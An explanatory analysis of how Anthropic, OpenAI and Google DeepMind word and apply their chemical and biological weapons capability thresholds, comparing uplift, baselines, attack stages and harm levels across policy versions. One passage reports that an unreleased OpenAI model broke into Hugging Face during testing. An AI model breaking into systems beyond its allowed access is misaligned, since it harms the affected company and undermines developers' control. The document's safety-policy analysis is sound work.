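# How AI developers' capability thresholds treat production and scale-up in chemical and biological weapons risk

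## What a capability threshold is and why production matters to it

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by an AI developer, at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards on a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models have thresholds for a few dangers they regard as catastrophic. Help with chemical or biological weapons is among the most common. The policy that contains the thresholds is a safety framework, which Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls the Frontier Safety Framework.

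The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had a framework and nine of them included capability thresholds. The companies' promises were voluntary, but the law now requires part of what they promised. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework and describe how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with both, and kept the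 Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

A developer could instead set its threshold by level of risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad, or by the amount of computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the association of the leading developers, explains why most have chosen ability. Risk is what everyone cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Testers can measure ability to some extent, and it affects risk but isn't the same thing, since a model may pass a threshold even when very few people would ever try to misuse it.

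### From a test result to safeguards

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with a threat model, an account of how somebody might use an AI model to cause severe harm. The developer then works out which abilities the AI model would need and defines the threshold in terms of them. Tests for these abilities include exam-style questions, sessions in which specialists probe the model and rate its help, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider several kinds of evidence together because a single test is rarely conclusive, but it says the right combination remains unclear.

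If the developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold, it applies safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes this as an "if-then" structure that ends with a judgement about whether the model is acceptable to release with those safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing a model that reaches Critical, whether or not it plans a release.

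In practice, the "if" can be much weaker than a finding of danger. Anthropic switched on stronger protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, although it had not shown that the model could help people with basic science training develop weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the model's test results had risen to the point where the company could no longer confidently rule this out. The protections included automatic filters that check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful information.

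What a developer does when a threshold is reached also varies. Under an earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic treated a threshold as a signal of "a corresponding need to upgrade the safeguards". The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists for each threshold what the company plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because a developer that stops while others carry on may leave the world no safer. Anyone judging a threshold therefore has to consider both where it is set and what the developer has actually promised to do on reaching it.

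Outsiders mostly see the results in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes such reports as public documentation of a developer's safety testing. A system card contains test scores and usually the developer's conclusion about each threshold. Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models together and gives its reasoning on the remaining risk.

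### Uplift and its baseline

Most of these thresholds concern uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. For example, suppose two groups of people who have never made a soufflé each try to make one. Both have a cookbook and the internet, but only one has an instructor to answer questions. The cookbook and the internet are the baseline, and the uplift is the difference in quality between the two groups' soufflés. If both groups do well, even an expert instructor has provided little uplift.

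Now suppose someone posts excellent soufflé videos online. The group without the instructor improves, so her measured uplift shrinks even though she teaches as well as before. Developers face the same problem because their baseline includes search engines, published research and sometimes other companies' models, all of which change. Some fix the baseline at a past year (2021 for OpenAI, 2023 for Anthropic), while others compare a model with whatever is available now. A moving baseline captures what one more model adds, but a series of models can each add a little and pass while the total rises substantially, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed year avoids this problem, but the comparison may be with conditions that no longer exist.

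Anthropic has run trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. This is evidence of uplift in planning, but nobody carried out the plans, and Anthropic itself describes such trials as "imperfect proxies" for the real thing.

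### The stages, and the claimed line between limited and mass harm

The path from a first idea to an attack has several stages. Planning is deciding what to attempt and how. Acquisition is getting what the plan requires. Production is making the material, and scale-up is going from a small amount to an amount that could harm many people. Formulation is putting the material into a usable form. Delivery is releasing it against its targets. Developers divide the path in their own ways and seldom use all of these terms, which come from the general language of the frameworks and related policy documents. An "end-to-end" test or threshold covers the whole path.

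The usual reason for giving the later stages particular weight when judging a threshold is that they separate an attack with limited harm from one with mass casualties. *Combating Terrorism* (1999), testimony from GAO, the audit agency of the United States Congress, gives an official version of this claim. According to the experts GAO consulted, terrorists without substantial help from a state would in most cases face significant technical and operational challenges in making and releasing agents "of sufficient quality and quantity" to kill or injure large numbers of people. Quantity depends on production and scale-up, while quality and release involve formulation and delivery.

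If this is right, two models with similar overall scores could differ greatly in the danger they pose. One might help a novice write a better plan and understand the science but not overcome the later obstacles, while the other might help with those obstacles. Evaluators who tested only the early stages could not distinguish the two. They could flag the less dangerous model, or pass a model that helps in the stages they did not test.

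But this is still a claim, and GAO's sentence supports it less than people sometimes assume. The sentence summarizes expert opinion from long before people could consult chatbots. It also covers making and releasing together, so it gives no basis for ranking scale-up above ordinary production as an obstacle, or delivery above either. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that information alone may not be enough to meet the practical requirements of creating a biological threat, but its examples mainly concern acquisition, a much earlier stage. Both sources treat practical obstacles as important, but identifying the decisive ones requires evidence of what has actually held people back, which a later section examines.

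An article in Time objects to drawing the line at mass casualties. It argues that safety systems built to react only to the worst cases will miss smaller attacks, and with them early signs of larger ones, since a person who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. The later stages still matter if this is right, but a developer can also have good reason to act when a model helps with the early ones.

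### Five questions for reading a threshold

Threshold texts are short, often a single sentence, and a small change of wording can move the line a long way. Five questions bring out most of what matters:

1. Who is helped?
2. How much are they helped, and against what baseline?
3. With which stages?
4. Towards how much harm?
5. With known weapons or novel ones?

In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum distils from its members' frameworks, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly enable people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources. The wording doesn't tie this baseline to a particular year. Because "or" joins acquisition, production and delivery, significant help with any one of them would be enough on a literal reading. Scale-up isn't mentioned. The wording also doesn't specify an amount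 of harm or distinguish known from novel threats, so it leaves two of the five questions unanswered. A developer who adopts it has to answer them elsewhere or leave them to judgement at the time.

"Significant" is probably the least precise word in the sentence. The Forum concedes that developers still have to decide for themselves what counts as significant, which makes it hard to compare thresholds across companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's earlier policy, which gave a fairly precise number for its threshold on automated AI research but none for the others, including weapons. Without a number or a described test result, an outsider cannot work out in advance which score would cross the threshold.

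Amounts of harm are somewhat easier to define, because governments have put figures on them. GAO defined mass casualties as at least 1,000 deaths or illnesses. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. An event that made 1,000 people ill and killed none would meet GAO's definition but fall well short of the British figure for deaths. In a capability threshold, "catastrophic" may mean either of these levels of harm or a much higher one.

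Thresholds for known weapons mostly concern people with little training, while thresholds for novel weapons mostly concern experts or well-funded teams, who might already be able to make a known weapon without a model's help. A finding about one kind of user is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Why public documents leave out detail

System cards answer these questions only in part. Some of the gaps are deliberate, because a full description of a test for dangerous capabilities, with the model's best answers, could itself help somebody do harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for such tests. It recommends that developers keep hazardous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

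Some gaps have different causes. Anthropic lists legal obligations, trade secrets and personal privacy alongside public safety as reasons for cutting material from its Risk Reports, and commits to disclosing that each cut was made. McCaslin and colleagues found that reports also often omit basic facts about method. Their checklist includes how many questions a test contained, who graded the answers, how human experts performed and what result would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out. Developers could usually publish most of this without helping an attacker.

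Redactions can leave a reader knowing that a model scored well on "weapons-related tasks" but unable to tell whether those tasks came close to scale-up or delivery. Anthropic calls a Risk Report "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Its policy requires an outside review of such a report only if the report also covers a model that has passed a separate threshold, for automated AI research. Anthropic's own leadership, its board or its oversight trust decides whether the redactions were significant. The outside reviewers receive a version with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require, and they publish their assessment, including whether they think the public redactions were reasonable.

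## Thresholds for help to people with little training

The lower threshold in a safety framework usually concerns people who have some technical training but are not specialists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such a threshold. All three require stronger safeguards for a model that could help these people carry out a chemical or biological attack, but the thresholds differ in their full wording.

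Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI's High threshold covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats".

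Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, sets two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level (CCL) if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and the uplift leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches the lower Tracked Capability Level (TCL) if its uplift to the same actors creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm".

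| Threshold | Who is helped | How much | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic, July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | "Significantly help" | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| High (OpenAI, April 2025) | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No amount in the threshold; the framework as a whole concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
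| CCL (Google, April 2026) | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift that adds expected harm | No generative AI | "Severe", with no figure |
| TCL (Google, April 2026) | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift that creates a material risk | No generative AI | "Significant but not severe", with no figure |

### Is OpenAI's text still current?

OpenAI's wording is the oldest of the three, and the company has announced that it will rewrite the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, August 2026). During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another, Astra, seemed likely to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

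OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and the security of research systems. It contains no new threshold wording and doesn't mention biology or chemistry.

OpenAI went on using the old framework afterwards. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it judged that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity "under our Preparedness Framework". Late that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still developing a framework for the safety arguments it wants to require before training runs. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has separate parts for tests of High and of Critical biological capabilities. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published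 the next day, is a plan for safeguards rather than a new set of thresholds. Its main headings are containment during research, monitoring inside the company and protection against misuse after release.

The April 2025 wording of High therefore still appears to be in force. OpenAI has said that the framework will change, so anyone relying on this wording should first check for a later version.

### Training or resources

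"Basic technical backgrounds" describes what people know, while "low to medium resourced", in its ordinary sense, describes what they have. Many people fit both descriptions, but some fit only one. A wealthy group whose members have no more than undergraduate degrees falls within CB-1 and High, but might be too well resourced for the CCL. The CCL could cover a few experienced specialists with very little money, but CB-1 and High would not.

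Google may intend "resourced" to include skill, which would bring the three closer together. But it defines neither the term nor the levels, even in the framework's glossary. The only other clue is in how Google explains the security level it recommends for models at the CCL. It writes that the actors who would gain the most uplift are unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing the model. This suggests fairly small groups, but it concerns their hacking skill and doesn't show how much scientific training they have.

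In earlier wording, which the Frontier Model Forum reprinted in May 2025, Anthropic assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The current policy includes none of these assumptions. Testers now have to decide how much money and time the imagined graduate has, and two testers could reasonably choose differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also differ on which technical backgrounds count. OpenAI's novice has a basic *relevant* technical background, while Anthropic's example is someone with any undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A civil engineer fits Anthropic's example but might not count as one of OpenAI's novices. This affects whom a developer should recruit for a trial, and it isn't obvious whether recruiting people who have studied biology is the more cautious choice. They know more to begin with,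 so a model has less to add, but they may also be better at asking it useful questions and noticing when an answer is wrong.

### Help that makes a difference

OpenAI's wording refers to "counterfactual" assistance, another term for uplift, so it excludes answers that the novice could easily have found in a library. Anthropic's "significantly help" does not clearly exclude such answers, because CB-1 has no stated baseline. Under a literal reading, a model could reach CB-1 by doing well what a search engine already does.

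Anthropic probably doesn't intend this. Its earlier wording compared the model with online resources from 2023, and its trials have used a comparison group with ordinary internet access. But the current policy mentions 2023 only alongside the threshold for novel weapons, where the comparison is with a hypothetical world in which the best AI models available are those from 2023. The policy doesn't make clear whether the same comparison applies to CB-1, whether Anthropic uses another baseline, or whether it left the question open on purpose.

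OpenAI's use of "enables" also requires that the meaningful assistance leave the novice able to create the threat. Read literally, this makes High harder to reach than CB-1, although "significantly" and "meaningful" look like near synonyms. A model that helped a novice with most of the process but left them unable to finish would have helped significantly without enabling them to create the threat.

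OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements, repeats the High wording as the second of three risk tiers and gives examples of what it means. A model in this tier gives accurate, detailed help that leads to successful troubleshooting and is similar to talking directly with an expert. A non-specialist would find it difficult to get the same information from the open internet or manuals. The lowest tier covers models that gather public information, give step-by-step guidance or deal with common faults. The line between the two tiers therefore depends on whether the help resembles an expert's.

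These examples are the most useful guide to "meaningful" in any of the three companies' texts. They also make the baseline less clear, because the tier's definition refers to the tools of 2021, while the example refers to the internet without giving a date. A model that offered something hard to find in 2021 but easy to find now would meet the test in the definition but not the one in the example.

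### 2021 tools or no generative AI

Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material. It includes everything else that has appeared since 2021, such as a clearer textbook or a better database, so it changes over time. OpenAI's baseline stays fixed at 2021.

Neither baseline is easy to reproduce in a trial, so a real control group will only approximate the one in the policy. A control group for OpenAI's baseline would have to use only what existed in 2021, and one for Google's would have to avoid the generative AI that is now part of many ordinary search tools.

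Both baselines exclude the other chatbots now on the market, which guards against "risk creep". But when Google decides whether to release a model, it considers, among other things, what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. A model can therefore reach the CCL against a baseline without AI, and Google can still find the remaining risk acceptable partly because of other companies' AI.

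Anthropic also permits such arguments, but with extra conditions. It commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If a comparison with other models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the company's oversight trust as well as the chief executive.

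### How much harm counts

None of the thresholds includes a number of deaths. OpenAI comes closest, because its framework as a whole covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its High threshold mentions only "known biological or chemical threats", some of which could cause much less harm.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the same sentence about novices but uses a much lower figure for harm. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model enabled novices to carry out an attack that could kill at most 100 people, the attack would be too small to meet OpenAI's own definition of severe harm but large enough to meet the one it uses for legal purposes. OpenAI warns that the two documents may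 define catastrophic risk differently, but it doesn't explain how this affects the novice threshold, which has the same wording in both.

OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the category that covers both. The tests might therefore miss a model that is unusually helpful with chemistry but ordinary in biology.

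Anthropic gives no figure for the "catastrophic damages" in CB-1. In a note elsewhere in its policy, it explains "catastrophic risk" as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. If "catastrophic damages" meant this, few attacks with known weapons would qualify. Anthropic applies another standard, consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, only to novel weapons. The bar for CB-1 is most likely lower than either of these, but Anthropic does not state it.

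Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" has two possible meanings, which could lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model that raises the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by one percentage point adds 100 expected deaths. If "severe scale" describes the attack, this model has reached the critical capability level (CCL), and so would a model that raised the chance by a thousandth as much. If it describes the expected harm, the model has reached the CCL only if Google considers 100 expected deaths severe.

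### Below severe harm

Google added the TCL in April 2026 to address significant risks that arise below the CCL, its main threshold. The addition implies that a model can be below the main threshold and still create a material risk of chemical or biological attacks that do real harm. Before then, readers could not tell from the framework whether a model below the CCL posed a risk of attacks of this size.

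The new threshold partly answers the objection in Time that safety systems built around mass casualties will miss smaller attacks. At the TCL, Google applies safeguards against misuse, assesses the remaining risk and requires an internal body to accept that risk before an external release. At the CCL, it takes the same steps and also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that severe risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. Two other measures apply only to the CCL. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly before it to warn that a model may soon reach it, and recommends a minimum level of security for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run the model.

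A less demanding process for less serious harm is sensible, but Google defines neither "significant" nor "severe", so outsiders cannot tell where one ends and the other begins. It is unclear, for example, whether the risk of an attack that killed 200 people would call for a safety case. The TCL, which covers significant harm, requires a *material* risk, while the CCL, which covers severe harm, requires only additional expected harm, with no minimum. Taken literally, even a trivial increase in the chance of severe harm would meet the CCL. Google may well want this difference, since it takes severe harm more seriously, but it would make the higher threshold surprisingly easy to reach.

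Neither CB-1 nor High is paired with a lower threshold of this kind. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work addresses many harms below its definition of severe, and its legal framework partly fills the gap with a figure of 50 deaths. Still, "below the threshold" in either company's documents does not mean "no risk of a deadly attack".

### Do developers agree?

The Frontier Model Forum claimed in May 2025 that developers' biosafety thresholds were typically "slight variations on the same core" idea of non-expert uplift. It based this on the frameworks of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The frameworks largely support the claim. Amazon's threshold concerned non-experts in the subject, Meta's concerned small groups with low or moderate skill, and those of Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI referred to people with limited training.

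The Forum grouped Google's threshold with Anthropic's, but Google's fitted the group less well. At the time, it referred to a "low-resourced actor" and did not mention scientific skill, whereas Anthropic's described attackers who had funding but lacked expertise.

Another difficulty is that "non-expert" covers both science or engineering graduates and people without such a degree, though a model might help the graduates a great deal and the others little. Microsoft classed someone with a science or engineering education as a "medium-skilled" actor, and giving such a person meaningful uplift with a known weapon counted as High. Low-skilled people came under a separate test at its top level, Critical. Anthropic and OpenAI would describe much the same graduate as having a basic background.

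The Forum also stated that every threshold describes the uplift as significant, meaningful or material. But Meta's threshold, as worded in the Forum's appendix, is based on whether people gain "sufficient" abilities to succeed at complex work, so it tests the result rather than the size of the help.

The texts have also changed since 2025. Anthropic has dropped the baseline year from CB-1 and added the condition about catastrophic damage. Google has widened its threshold from low-resourced actors to low- and medium-resourced ones, and now refers to additional expected harm instead of a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties. These changes have not made the two companies' wording more similar. METR looked for common elements across the whole range of frameworks and concluded that each policy is unique and reflects its own approach to risk.

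So the developers agree that they should watch for help to non-experts, but they have not agreed on a threshold. The Forum's more careful statement supports this reading. It reports full consensus only on the importance of *measuring* uplift for low-skilled people, even though the Forum, as the developers' own association, has some reason to emphasise agreement. A finding that a model is below its own developer's threshold does not necessarily mean that it is below another company's.

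### A model that only saves time

A hypothetical case shows how far the wordings can diverge. Suppose that 100 novices attempt a task that all of the thresholds cover. With ordinary tools, 10 succeed after 18 months, and the other 90 would fail however long they continued. With a model's help, the same 10 succeed after nine months and the other 90 still fail, so the model halves the time needed without changing who succeeds.

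In the Frontier Model Forum's account, a model crosses the threshold if its assistance meaningfully reduces the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers have traditionally needed. A model that halves the time would probably cross it, because almost anyone would consider that a meaningful reduction.

OpenAI's definition of High, by contrast, uses the word "enables", and on the natural reading the model stays below it. The model has enabled no one, because the 10 could already do the task and the 90 still cannot. Two other passages in the framework make this less certain. OpenAI describes the danger behind High as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and quicker work might make them more frequent. It also tracks a type of risk only if the outcome would be impossible without advanced AI at the same scale, by the same actor or for the same cost, and time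 is a kind of cost. But OpenAI uses these passages to explain why it tracks this area at all, not to define High.

Whether the model reaches Google's thresholds depends on what people do with the time they save. Expected harm per year is roughly *n* × *p* × *h*, where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that each succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. In the example, *p* and *h* don't change. If *n* doesn't change either, there is no additional expected harm and the model is below both the CCL and the TCL. If twice as many people try because projects are shorter, expected harm doubles. Testing the model can't show which will happen, because *n* depends on people's motives and circumstances. The "reference scenarios" might settle the question by specifying the number of attempts, but Google hasn't published them.

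Halving the time looks like significant help in the everyday sense, so the model has arguably reached CB-1 under Anthropic's current wording. But Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry, printed beside the threshold, uses a different measure. Under it, developers would need a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. If the number of attempts stays the same, a developer could make that argument for this model without any safeguards.

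Anthropic's earlier wording, with its limit of one year, would have given a much clearer result. None of the 100 novices would have finished without the model and 10 would have finished with it, so the time saved would have counted as a change in success. Any trial with a deadline has the same effect. In Anthropic's planning trials, which lasted up to two days, a participant who worked faster could hand in a better plan, so the score alone could not show whether the model had helped participants do something they otherwise couldn't or only helped them work faster.

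## Thresholds for help to expert teams and state programmes

A model that helps novices could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the novice threshold in March 2025, and said it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. Help to experts hardly changes the number of possible attackers, because there are few expert teams, but it might allow such a team to create something much worse. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each have a higher threshold, which mostly concerns novel weapons.

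Under the formula for expected harm, *n* × *p* × *h*, a few attackers with a very deadly weapon can add more expected deaths than many attackers with a weaker one. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out an attack that kills 1,000 people, which adds 100 expected deaths a year. Five expert teams, each with the same chance of carrying out an attack that kills five million, add 2,500. If the teams' chance of success is a hundred times lower, they add only 25, fewer than the novices. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers, so it makes sense to watch for help to both groups.

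OpenAI builds the difference between existing and new threats into its general definitions. Models at the High threshold "significantly increase existing risk vectors", while models at the Critical threshold might create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, put the risk from known weapons at "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones at low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

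Expert teams may also be harder to stop, because they are more likely than novices to find a reliable way round a model's filters, or to steal the model and run it without any. For models above its upper threshold, Anthropic recommends industry-wide safeguards that would hold even against attackers with plenty of money and staff. It expects this to mean security at roughly the fourth of the five levels that RAND, a research organisation, has defined for protecting AI models from theft.

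### Three wordings in fourteen months

Anthropic introduced its upper threshold in March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy. A model would reach it if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic's examples were designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers. A model that only helped a state make a known weapon much faster could therefore have qualified. The threshold also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, and it set no minimum amount of harm.

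Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. In the first Risk Report under it, Anthropic described the danger as moderately resourced attackers, "including, for example, expert-backed teams", making or obtaining novel chemical or biological weapons and using them. The attackers no longer had to be a state, but the weapon now had to be novel and have the potential for harms "far beyond those of past catastrophes in this category such as COVID-19". Anthropic called this an "inherently uncertain threat model".

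Version 3.3, from May 2026, changed the threshold again, and Anthropic listed no further change to it in version 3.4 in July. The threshold now covers AI systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic explains that this means a well-resourced team could use the model to get all the way from design to use, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The policy lists this threshold under the heading "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" and does not use the short name CB-2.

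| Version | Who is helped | How much | With which weapons | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | "Substantially uplift" | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, whether novel or not | Not stated |
| 3.0 (February 2026), as the Risk Report describes the threat | Moderately resourced attackers, such as expert-backed teams | Not stated | Novel chemical or biological | "Far beyond" COVID-19 |
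| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | A well-resourced team | Replaces a scarce specialist, from design to use | Novel chemical or biological | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic's policy now describes the attackers as "well-resourced" instead of "moderately resourced", but this may be only a change of label. In February, Anthropic used both labels for the same threat, describing the attackers as moderately resourced and then assessing its best model by whether it could help "already well-resourced actors". A footnote to the current policy gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned PhDs at top international universities. Anthropic explains that it has in mind teams that would be realistic for actual attackers. Many state programmes could spend far more than the programme in this example.

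### Replacing one of a few hundred people

Another footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of "a small number" of specialists, which makes the threshold fairly demanding. Suppose 300 people in the world could lead a certain kind of project, and another 5,000 know the field well but could not lead one. A model as good as one of the 5,000 would be extremely useful to a team of recent graduates, but it would be below CB-2 because the team would still need one of the 300.

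This wording at least suggests an ideal test, which would compare a team that has the model with a similar team that has one of the specialists. If the two did equally well, the model could take the specialist's place. But nobody can responsibly ask either team to carry out the real task, so evaluators have to use safer tasks that may differ from it in important ways. They would also have to recruit from the same few hundred people. A test that used ordinary experts could show that a model matches them, but not whether it matches the people the threshold is about.

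In a footnote, Anthropic explains that "otherwise" in the threshold refers, for example, to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without this baseline, the threshold could become impossible to meet as AI improved. If the models of 2026 let thousands of people do what only hundreds could do before, the expertise would no longer be scarce, and a later model could not count as replacing it. With a fixed year, evaluators ask what the team would have needed before such models existed.

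The fixed year fits poorly with the threshold's opening sentence, in which scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. If AI makes that expertise plentiful, another barrier will become the main one. A model could then do work that required a world-leading specialist in 2023 without removing the new main barrier. Such a model seems to reach CB-2 under the sentence about recruiting specialists, but may not under the sentence about the primary barrier.

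The opening sentence is also a factual claim that could be wrong. If practical work holds teams back more than a shortage of top experts does, a model could replace the expert and the team might still fail. The requirement that the team get from design to use partly guards against this, since a model that helped only with the design would not meet it.

### Did the May revision only clarify the threshold?

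In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". This suggests that its concern stayed the same and that the revision only corrected wording that had described it poorly.

This has some merit. Both wordings concern novel weapons with the potential for enormous harm, and both cover using the weapon as well as making it. The February wording would also have been very hard to apply. It is difficult to judge whether a weapon that doesn't exist could do as much damage as COVID-19, and harder still to judge whether the damage would go "far beyond" that. It is also hard to establish whether a model can do a specialist's work, but evaluators can at least collect evidence on it.

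Anthropic has been willing to say when it thinks a change is only a clarification. It described the changes in version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, as "mostly clarificatory", and added that neither of the two main ones significantly changed the policy's substance. It made no such comment about the May change, in version 3.3. It wrote that this version "revises" the threshold, and listed "minor terminology changes" as a separate item.

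A better test than Anthropic's choice of verb is whether the same model could fall on different sides of the two wordings. Three hypothetical models suggest that it could:

- **A model that helps with a less destructive weapon.** It takes the place of a world-leading specialist and allows a well-funded team to develop and use a novel weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, but no worse. This model reaches the May threshold. It is below the February one, because the damage would not be far beyond that of COVID-19.
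- **A model that gives partial help.** It makes the hardest part of the work much easier for a team that wants a far more destructive weapon, but the team still has to recruit a specialist for the rest. This model is below the May threshold. It would probably have counted in February, when Anthropic judged its best model by whether it could provide "uplift".
- **A model that only experts can use well.** The team already has a world-leading specialist, and the model makes her twice as productive. But it makes mistakes that only she would notice, so a team without her would get little from it. February's example of "expert-backed teams" seems to describe this case exactly. Under the May wording, the model replaces nobody.

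The last two comparisons are less certain on the February side, because the Risk Report's summary of the threat doesn't specify how much help would count. The difference in harm is clear from the wording alone. The revision can therefore change which models cross the threshold, which makes it more than a clarification in practice, even if it is faithful to what Anthropic always intended.

Anthropic also made the threshold easier to reach by lowering the level of harm required, but apparently made it harder to reach by raising the level of help required. The requirement for help may well matter sooner, since a model will probably be able to assist specialists for some time before it can replace them. During that time, it could meet the February threshold but not the current one.

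Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its assessment of one model under both wordings. Until then, anyone comparing its findings over time needs to know which version of the policy applied, because a model found to be below the upper threshold in April 2026 might not be below the one that took effect in May.

### What Anthropic promises above its upper threshold

Anthropic has also changed its response to a model at this level. In version 2.1, it expected the upper threshold to require a new, higher set of protections called AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), which it had not yet fully defined. The security part of ASL-4 was supposed to prevent states from stealing a model.

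Under its current policy, when a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It already maintains ASL-3 for models that have reached only the novice threshold, so it doesn't promise stronger protections at CB-2. It also plans to identify the most worrying ways such a threat could develop, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to it early.

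Anthropic now lists the stronger safeguards, including those against well-staffed attackers, among its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following them on its own. So although the May revision lowered the level of harm needed to meet the threshold, a model that meets it may trigger weaker safeguards than the 2025 policy envisaged.

### OpenAI's two routes to Critical

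A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". It also reaches the threshold if it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat by itself when connected to the right tools and equipment.

The expert condition is closer to CB-2 than the other condition is. OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous threat is one comparable to a novel agent in "Class A", the most serious category used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to create such threats could cause millions of deaths. COVID-19 also killed millions, so Anthropic's May revision brought its bar for harm closer to OpenAI's.

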